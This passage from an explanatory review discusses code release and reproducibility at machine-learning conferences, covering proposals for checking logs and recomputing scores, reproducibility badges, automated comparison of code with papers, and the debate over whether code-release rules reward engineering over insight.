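| ICLR | April | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| CVPR | June | 43.3% | 38.7% |
| ICML | July | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| ICCV | October | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| NeurIPS | December | 47.2% | 36.4% |

The two largest falls are at the two conferences held last. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, NeurIPS 2025 authors had only weeks after the conference to publish their code, while 2021 authors had years. Part of the decline may therefore disappear as more authors release their code. Late releases can't explain why CVPR's share has drifted down since 2022.

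The survey may also have missed code that NeurIPS papers did link to. The number of NeurIPS papers without a web address fell from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, probably because the published papers now end with the checklist, whose template links to NeurIPS's own policy pages. In 2025 the model picked out a "code" link in 96% of the papers, but the script could not download anything from 41% of those links, and the model may sometimes have chosen a policy page instead of the real repository.

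The share of theoretical papers has been falling, so a shift towards theory doesn't explain the decline. Hicsonmez and colleagues blame the pressure to publish more and faster, but don't measure it. They also found that papers with code have more than twice as many citations on average, yet the share of papers with code has not risen much above half.

### Releasing the trained model only

Companies that won't publish their training code often release the trained weights and the inference code, sometimes under a restrictive licence. Hicsonmez and colleagues call this a compromise that people usually accept. In their data, the share of papers with inference code but no training code rose between 2024 and 2025 from 2.9% to 5.4% at CVPR, from 3.7% to 6.4% at ICLR and from 3.5% to 5.0% at ICML.

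Some releases give readers no way to learn what data the model was trained on, so weights trained partly on the test images would still give the published score. The November 2024 release of AlphaFold 3 was one of these.

### Checking logs and recomputing the score

Hicsonmez and colleagues would prefer full code but think organisers will not require it. They propose that conferences ask authors for evidence they can share even when their code is secret. Their procedure has two levels, which a conference could introduce one at a time.

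At the first level, authors submit the logs that training software writes during their main experiments. For each run, the logs include the size of the data set and the model, the computing power used, the training settings, the error after each step, and the final scores. A reviewer can compare these with the paper without seeing the training code. Suppose the invented classifier was trained with 200 passes through the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, in batches of 128. Each pass takes 391 steps, one per batch, so the log should end after 78,200 steps. If it ends after 93,800, each pass covered about 60,000 images, and the authors probably also trained on the data set's 10,000 test images.

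At the second level, the reviewer recomputes scores from saved predictions. For the invented classifier, the authors would provide the network's 10,000 answers, the correct labels, and a short program that compares them. The reviewer reads the program, runs it, and checks whether it counts 9,400 correct answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues recommend packaging all this as an online notebook so that the reviewer has nothing to install.

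The reviewer rates the logs as consistent with the paper, inconclusive or inconsistent, and rates the recomputed scores similarly. The area chair settles the final rating, and the conference publishes it alongside the paper and the submitted material. Authors who submit no material must give a reason, for instance that the paper is theoretical or the data are private. Before the conference opens, a reviewer also checks that any code links in accepted papers lead to actual code. This would catch the empty repositories in the survey, but the reviewer would not test whether the code is complete.

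The extra work looks modest. Hicsonmez and colleagues expect the whole check to take under an hour for most papers. If one reviewer checks each paper, a NeurIPS reviewer with four to six papers would check one, or occasionally two. Their evidence is thin, since they timed five experienced reviewers on two of their own example scripts, and no conference has tried the procedure yet.

Logs could have cleared up one of the failures that Shehzad and colleagues found in recommender systems. The settings released with DGCF did not reproduce its published scores, and a log would have recorded the ones that did. Checking the log and predictions would probably have missed the leak in KGIN's files, because the training and test data overlapped in the data set itself. The log would still have shown the expected number of steps, and the predictions would still have matched the labels.

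Hicsonmez and colleagues also accept that authors can cheat. A program can recognise test examples by their identifiers and look up the right answers, and its predictions would pass the recomputation. Authors can also forge logs and predictions, which AI has made easy. The procedure still has some value against fraud, because an author caught with forged logs can't plausibly claim they were a mistake. It works better against careless mistakes, some of which authors would find themselves while preparing the files.

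In 2026, CVPR required authors to complete a form on their computing resources, and Hicsonmez and colleagues note that authors could also upload logs. A separate committee reads the forms and reviewers never see them, so the forms have no bearing on whether a paper's score is right.

### Badges and checks after publication

A badge is a mark that a publisher attaches to a paper to certify something about its artefacts or results. Badges are optional, so organisers can set a higher standard for them than they could for all papers. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, ACM has five badges, and only two concern results. "Results Reproduced" means that other people obtained the results with the authors' artefacts, and "Results Replicated" means that they did so without them. The other three certify that the artefacts are available, that they work, or that they are especially easy to reuse.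 A reader who takes any badge as proof that a paper's numbers are correct will be wrong fairly often. For example, 13 software-engineering papers had a badge for reusable artefacts but also had inconsistencies in their tables.

The journal *IEEE Access* has one badge for available code and another for code that its staff have run and found to produce the output the authors describe. ICPR, a pattern-recognition conference, has awarded a reproducibility badge since 2016. Its reviewers examine the code only after the paper has been accepted, so authors don't risk rejection by submitting it.

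López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and conference proceedings to continue reproducibility checks after publication and open them to anyone. An independent team would submit a report with its code, the claims it checked, a comparison of its results with the published ones, and details such as the hardware, the random seeds and the tolerance it allowed. If the report passed peer review, the original paper would receive a badge for a reproduction or a replication, as ACM defines those terms. The journal would link only the first two successful checks to the paper, to steer people towards papers that nobody has checked.

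Under the proposal, having a coding agent translate the original code into another language would not count as replication, because the agent could carry over any bug. Verifiers would have to disclose whether they had access to the original code, and journals would treat a false statement as misconduct. The rule relies on verifiers being honest, and they may not know whether the agent was trained on the code.

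Another weakness of badges is that they record only successes. Under the proposal, a partial reproduction earns nothing. A reader who sees no badge can't tell whether several teams have tried and failed or nobody has tried.

### Comparing the code with the text automatically

Reviewers rarely have time to read a whole program, so Hicsonmez and colleagues hope that language models will report where the code departs from the paper, leaving reviewers to check only the flagged places. They are optimistic because Paper2Code, which presents a system that writes programs from papers, found that a model was nearly as good as people at rating how well a repository matched its paper. But Hu and colleagues found that strong models detect fewer than half of the real discrepancies. Such models can still help a reviewer who would otherwise not have looked at the code, provided that nobody takes a clean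 report as proof that the code matches the paper.

NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted code to any language model it has not approved, to protect authors' unpublished work. In 2026 it planned an experiment in which reviewers could use an approved model on some of the papers they review. Reviewers for the evaluations and data sets track may not use language models at all, though NeurIPS gives them an automatic report on each new data set that covers, for example, whether the links work and the documentation is complete. Under these rules, conferences would have to run a code comparison themselves, on a system that can't leak proprietary programs.

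Hicsonmez and colleagues also imagine an independent server where authors would upload their code, data and models. The server would run everything, and a language model would check for tricks such as answers written into the program. They think this system would cost too much to build and secure in the near future.

STAI-X planned a smaller check for its accepted papers in 2026. Its organisers ask authors to list every figure and table in the main text that comes from an experiment, with the exact command that produces it, the expected output, the running time, and how far a new result may differ from the published one. The example in the instructions allows a difference of half a percentage point for an average over five seeds. Authors also mark each result as reproducible, partly reproducible or not reproducible. The organisers don't check results in the last group, so an author can exempt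 the result that most needs checking by declaring it not reproducible.

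## Do code-release rules reward engineering over scientific insight?

Conferences encourage authors to release code because they expect it to improve research. Some critics fear it will make research worse, because if code counts towards acceptance and reputation, researchers will put more effort into building software and less into working out why a method works.

Drummond (2018), in *Reproducible research: a minority opinion*, expected code checks to make reviewers look less critically at what papers said. Researchers are under pressure to publish more, which he calls "paper inflation", and he thought reviewers were already writing shorter reviews as a result. Checking every paper's code would take more of their time. Reviewers in a hurry make judgements that are easy to reach and justify, so he expected them to check that the code and data had arrived in the right form. Conferences would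 end up accepting papers on "narrow technical criteria". He also thought researchers would see the checks as policing and trust each other less, and that most submitted programs would go unused, since many papers attract few citations or none.

Drummond offered no data for this. He wrote that he was appealing to intuition, as the supporters of mandatory code had done.

Raff and Farris add that released code creates a moral hazard, the carelessness that protection from a risk can cause. They hold that authors should distil their contribution and explain it well, but that those who release code can leave the awkward details to the repository and still gain users and citations. Reviewers can run the code, see that "it works", and never check that it does what the paper describes. Raff and Farris don't think reading the code solves this, and cite research which found that people process code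 differently from prose.

In 2019, ICML came close to inviting authors to use code to make up for unclear writing. It told them that submitted code would give them "an extra chance" to clarify the details if something in the paper was unclear, and it promised "increased visibility" to papers with code.

The objection combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others: reviewers favour papers with polished code, authors spend effort on packaging that they would otherwise spend on understanding, readers adopt methods they don't understand, and credit is concentrated on a few well-engineered repositories.

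### Do reviewers favour polished code?

Submissions with code scored higher at NeurIPS 2019, but that may only be because well-organised teams write better papers. Reviewers seldom look at code closely enough to notice its polish. In the 74 vision submissions that Hicsonmez and colleagues handled, only two reviews mentioned the code, though several reviewers asked when the authors would release it and one complained that a paper had none "for verification". Hicsonmez and colleagues add that reviewers sometimes give authors credit for promising code. A promise involves no engineering, so these reviewers were probably rewarding apparent openness.

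Other anecdotes suggest that reviewers are biased towards novelty and undervalue solid engineering. Hicsonmez and colleagues say simple methods are increasingly hard to publish, even when they beat all their rivals, because reviewers object that they lack technical novelty. They think this pushes authors towards needlessly complicated methods. Raff and Farris report that reviewers for the first NeurIPS track for data sets and benchmarks complained that submissions contained no new algorithms, although the track was explicitly not about algorithms.

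This evidence doesn't refute Drummond, because he was predicting what reviewers would do if they had to check code. The large machine-learning conferences don't require that, so his prediction is still untested there. His argument is stronger against compulsory code review than against asking authors to publish their code after acceptance.

### Does packaging take time from understanding?

No study discussed here measures how authors divide their time between tidying code and thinking about their results. The biostatistician Roger Peng, whom Drummond quotes, wrote in 2011 that researchers could publish code "for almost no additional cost". *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) lists the extra effort and the risk of publishing a program that contains errors among the obstacles to releasing code.

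Hicsonmez and colleagues write that AI coding assistants can now do much of the cleaning and reorganising of code. In their view, most of the remaining time goes into making sure that the program installs, finds its data and reproduces the paper's numbers. That work checks the result, which is part of the science.

Published code doesn't suggest that researchers spend a lot of time on it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models, which test, for example, whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful answers. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each available repository, with a limit of four hours, and the team kept the better result. Only 39% ran without modification, and only 16% had a flawless installation guide. These percentages match 12 and 5 of the 31 benchmarks, so the four with no public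 repository seem to have been counted as failures. Even so, people publish benchmarks for others to run, so if researchers were neglecting ideas in favour of packaging, these benchmarks should have been better packaged.

In Raff's 255 attempts to rebuild papers' results from the text, papers with released code were, if anything, slightly easier to rebuild than those without. We would expect the opposite if releasing code made authors explain less.

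*Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gives another rough indicator, from Brazil's main AI conference. The share of papers linking to code or data rose from 8.9% in 2015 to 57.3% in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share with a separate section on limitations or future work rose from 12.5% to 51.7%. Having such a section is weak evidence of how hard the authors thought, but they don't seem to have dropped these sections to make time for code.

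Another trend at BRACIS fits the objection better. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of papers whose main contribution was an algorithm or a theoretical analysis fell from 59% to 23%, while the share presenting a particular model rose from 27% to 46%. But research on large language models also grew, from no papers before 2020 to 19% in 2024, and that growth explains the shift at least as well as code sharing does.

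### Do readers adopt methods they don't understand?

This claim has the best support. Researchers who used PPO credited its success to the wrong part of the method, and users of word2vec's CBOW method inherited a mistake in the released code.

Enthusiasm for a paper can also form quickly. *GitScholar* (2026) uses reactions on GitHub, a website where many researchers post their code, to predict which papers will have the most impact. One to two weeks after publication, those reactions predicted later success at least as well as the authors' academic reputation. Adding them to a model that already used author and citation data raised its precision by up to 12 percentage points. Two weeks is rarely enough time to establish why a method works, so the early interest must rest largely on something else.

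GitHub stars, which work much like bookmarks, show interest in a repository but not necessarily adoption. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that some repositories have thousands of stars even though they contain no code and merely introduce a paper. The early reactions may therefore partly reflect publicity.

Chu and colleagues studied which features of safety benchmarks correlate with adoption, which they measured by citations. Benchmarks whose code ran as supplied had more citations (p = 0.004), as did those by prominent authors. Citations were not significantly related to maintainability or to code quality as scored by Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. With only 31 benchmarks, the study could have missed a weak effect of quality. The result suggests that researchers choose code for its convenience, which supports the claim about adoption and weakens the one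 about polish.

Convenient code can also hide differences in how people run it. Some repositories use OpenAI's software library without saying which version they need. Version 1.0 changed the library in ways that could break older programs, and users had to fix them in their own ways. Two papers might then report scores on the same benchmark that are not comparable.

Using a method without understanding it is often sensible, and Drummond does it himself. He writes that he benefits most from long-established software, especially trustworthy routines from fields only loosely connected to his own, such as computational geometry. He sees much less use for code from recent research. This distinction is reasonable, but a program becomes trustworthy partly because people used it while it was new and reported its faults.

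Withholding code would not prevent uninformed adoption either. Many people programmed Adam from the paper and kept its unexplained default settings.

### Does credit gather around a few repositories?

Researchers who borrow or modify someone else's code often acknowledge it in their own repository. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of acknowledgements. Borrowing has also become more common. By their counts, the share of downloaded repositories that acknowledge another rose from 34% to 48% at CVPR and from 13% to 25% at ICML between 2021 and 2025.

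The 81.5% figure may not be unusual, because scientific credit is usually very uneven. At BRACIS, the top 1% of papers have 27% of the citations, and the top 10% have 59%. The paper that introduced BERTimbau, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese, has 1,008 of the 6,765 citations. Almeida and colleagues trace the study of such uneven distributions back to 1976, long before anyone required or encouraged releasing code. Blaming code rules would require evidence that credit has become more concentrated since conferences introduced them, which a single figure for 2021–2025 can't provide.

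Acknowledgements also measure only credit for code, so a paper with an important theorem and no program gets no acknowledgements, however much it influences the field.

Money may explain why some repositories are acknowledged most, more than careful engineering does. Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that much recent progress builds on foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt, whose makers release the weights but not always the training code or data. Few teams can afford to train such a model. If credit goes mainly to the teams that can, code-release rules are unlikely to be the main cause.

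Some researchers reward code directly. Hicsonmez et al. have colleagues who never compare their own methods with those in a paper that has no code, so a good idea published without code loses recognition. These colleagues have a practical reason, since without code they would have to reimplement the rival method or trust its published score. The practice isn't part of any conference rule discussed here.

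### Why do papers with code receive more citations?

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Advocates can present this as a benefit of sharing, and critics as a sign that the field values code over ideas, but both interpretations assume that the code caused the citations.

Several studies have found a similar association. Zhou and colleagues report that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from each year between 2016 and 2020 all had code. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020) found a strong correlation (0.72) between citations and GitHub stars among 503 papers from 2017. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that software engineering papers with repositories had fewer citations than others in GitHub's early years and more from 2016 onwards, but concluded that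 the cause is impossible to establish.

One likely explanation is that well-known laboratories release code more often and would receive more citations anyway. Suppose that releasing code had no effect on citations and 400 papers were divided as follows.

| | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from well-known laboratories, 100 citations each | 80 | 20 |
| Papers from other teams, 20 citations each | 90 | 210 |
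| Average citations per paper | 58 | 27 |

Papers with code would still average more than twice as many citations. Differences between topics could have the same effect, because theoretical papers often have no code and may have a smaller audience. The order may also be reversed, if authors publish their code only after a paper attracts attention.

*Twin Papers* (2022) shows how such an association can disappear. It tested whether having "learning" in the title brings a paper more citations, using papers from two conferences on theoretical computer science and two on machine learning. A simple comparison gave an effect of 0.132 on the study's scale, but comparing pairs of similar papers gave −0.017. Machine-learning papers attract more citations than theory papers and are more likely to have "learning" in the title.

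*Papers with code or without code?* (2023), which Almeida and colleagues cite, used this kind of matching for code and estimated that a paper's citation rate rises by about 20% after its authors create a repository. If that is roughly right for the leading conferences too, most of the twofold gap comes from other differences between the papers.

Among BRACIS papers at least three years old, those with code or data averaged 12.5 citations and the others 7.2, but the median was 4 in both groups and the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). The gap in averages came almost entirely from one paper, BERTimbau, without which the first average falls to about 7.7. Papers with a free preprint had a median of 10 citations, against 4 for those without. BRACIS proceedings are behind paywalls, so the preprints may have helped by making papers easier to access, although authors who post them may differ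 in other ways.

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) comes closest to comparing the rewards for code and for explanation. It responds to a 2021 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, who concluded that findings that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that succeed. Raff objected that they had pooled fields with very different citation habits and used a statistical model that assumes the variance equals the mean, although the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. He instead modeled each paper's citations year by year and treated each field separately. He found no link between replication and citations in economics, psychology or social science, and a positive link in medicine.

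He then applied the model to the machine-learning papers he had tried to rebuild from their text. Those he managed to rebuild received more citations, and so did those with released code. If the field rewarded code at the expense of clear writing, the papers he could rebuild should not have been cited more.

The result is only a correlation, in a sample that Raff largely chose himself, and popularity may have made some of the papers easier to rebuild. Readers can't check his analysis exactly, because he added a little noise to the data he released. He added it to protect authors whose methods he had failed to rebuild, after receiving many emails about the original study, some of them heated.

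Even if releasing code were proven to increase citations, that would not settle whether code-release rules reward engineering over scientific insight. Researchers may cite a paper with code because they could check the result, compare it fairly with their own or build on it, which are all good scientific reasons.

### What do defenders of code rules reply?

Defenders of code rules can answer that in machine learning the engineering detail is often the finding. A researcher who dismissed PPO's extra changes as mere engineering would have misunderstood the method. But Engstrom and colleagues could not tell from the released program which changes mattered, and needed a long series of experiments to find out. Insight can therefore depend on engineering, but authors who release code still need to explain which details count.

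Shared code also lets other people do that work, as Engstrom's team did for PPO and Goldberg for word2vec. Drummond is probably right that most released programs will have few users. But nobody knows in advance which papers will matter, and an unused program does the field little harm unless somebody has to review or maintain it. The group that met at Yale Law School, whose proposal he was criticising, did want a community to maintain the code. Conferences that only encourage authors to publish their code don't ask for that.

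Another reply is that researchers were chasing benchmark scores before conferences had code policies. Drummond himself warned in the title of a 2010 paper with Nathalie Japkowicz that statistical benchmarking was "addictive", nine years before NeurIPS introduced its code policy. The policy can't have started the habit, but it could make it worse, because it is easier to gain half a point by adjusting a downloaded program than by writing a new one. Donoho, though, welcomes this ease of reuse.

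Conferences can also exempt papers whose main claim doesn't rest on experiments. An ICML area chair writes in *ICML 2019 encouraged code submission. That is great!* (2019) that an experiment may be only a sanity check in a paper with a theorem, while experiments do "the heavy lifting" in an applied paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues allow similar exemptions in their proposal for checking logs and scores.

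Exempting small teams is harder to defend, because their results are no less likely to be wrong. Their difficulty is finding time to clean up their code, and a conference could reduce that burden by accepting the code as it is, since even untidy code records the settings.

Peng gave a more general answer in *Reproducible Research: With Us or Against Us?* (2012), after reading an earlier, unpublished version of Drummond's paper. He more or less agreed with all of Drummond's objections but drew "the exact opposite conclusion". In his 2011 article, Peng had called reproducibility a minimum standard for work that others can't practically replicate in full. If a conference treats code as a minimum standard, a paper either meets it or doesn't, so authors gain nothing from polishing the code further.

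This suggests that a mandate might reward engineering less than encouragement does. When half the papers have code, a paper with code stands out, and ICML's offer of extra visibility in 2019 increased that advantage. If every paper had code, having it would earn no special credit. Reviewers might then start comparing code quality, as Drummond feared, unless the conference told them not to.

### What happens where code is compulsory?

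Most leading machine-learning venues have only encouraged code, so there is very little evidence about how a mandate would affect research there. The nearest thing to a test is the 2019 NeurIPS programme. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with code rose by about 20 points between 2018 and 2019, to more than 60%, and concluded that the programme had worked, but the share had already been rising from 27.6% in 2016. It also at least tripled between 2016 and 2021 at leading robotics and control conferences, which did not explicitly encourage code, although it reached only about 5% and 2.6% there. None of these figures measures the quality of the ideas in the papers.

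*Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*, a blog post about ICML's 2019 policy, called the policy an experiment and asked for "a real assessment of success/failure". That assessment is still missing for the policy's effect on scientific insight.

Venues with stricter rules, such as VLDB and IPOL, could supply evidence, but none of the studies discussed here compares their papers before and after a mandate. *Trust but Verify* (Willis and Stodden, 2020) is a qualitative study of seven reproducibility initiatives that lists nine decisions a journal has to make when designing one. It was not designed to measure whether such initiatives change which questions researchers choose or how well they explain their answers.

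*Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports a survey in which some journal editors described the effects they had noticed. One respondent mentioned extra editorial work and slower acceptance, which supports Drummond's concern about workload. Another reported that citations rose by an average of 15% after one year and 33% after two. These are informal observations with no comparison group described, and authors who take part in such schemes may be unusually careful. One journal rewards authors with a second article about the reproducible version of their work. This gives them credit for the engineering without affecting how the original idea is judged, although a single study then adds two papers to their record.

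A conference could test the moral-hazard argument directly. Before authors write their papers, it could tell a randomly chosen half that they must release code and let the rest choose. People or AI agents would then try to rebuild the methods from the text alone, without knowing which group each paper came from. If Raff and Farris are right, methods from the group required to release code should be harder to rebuild.
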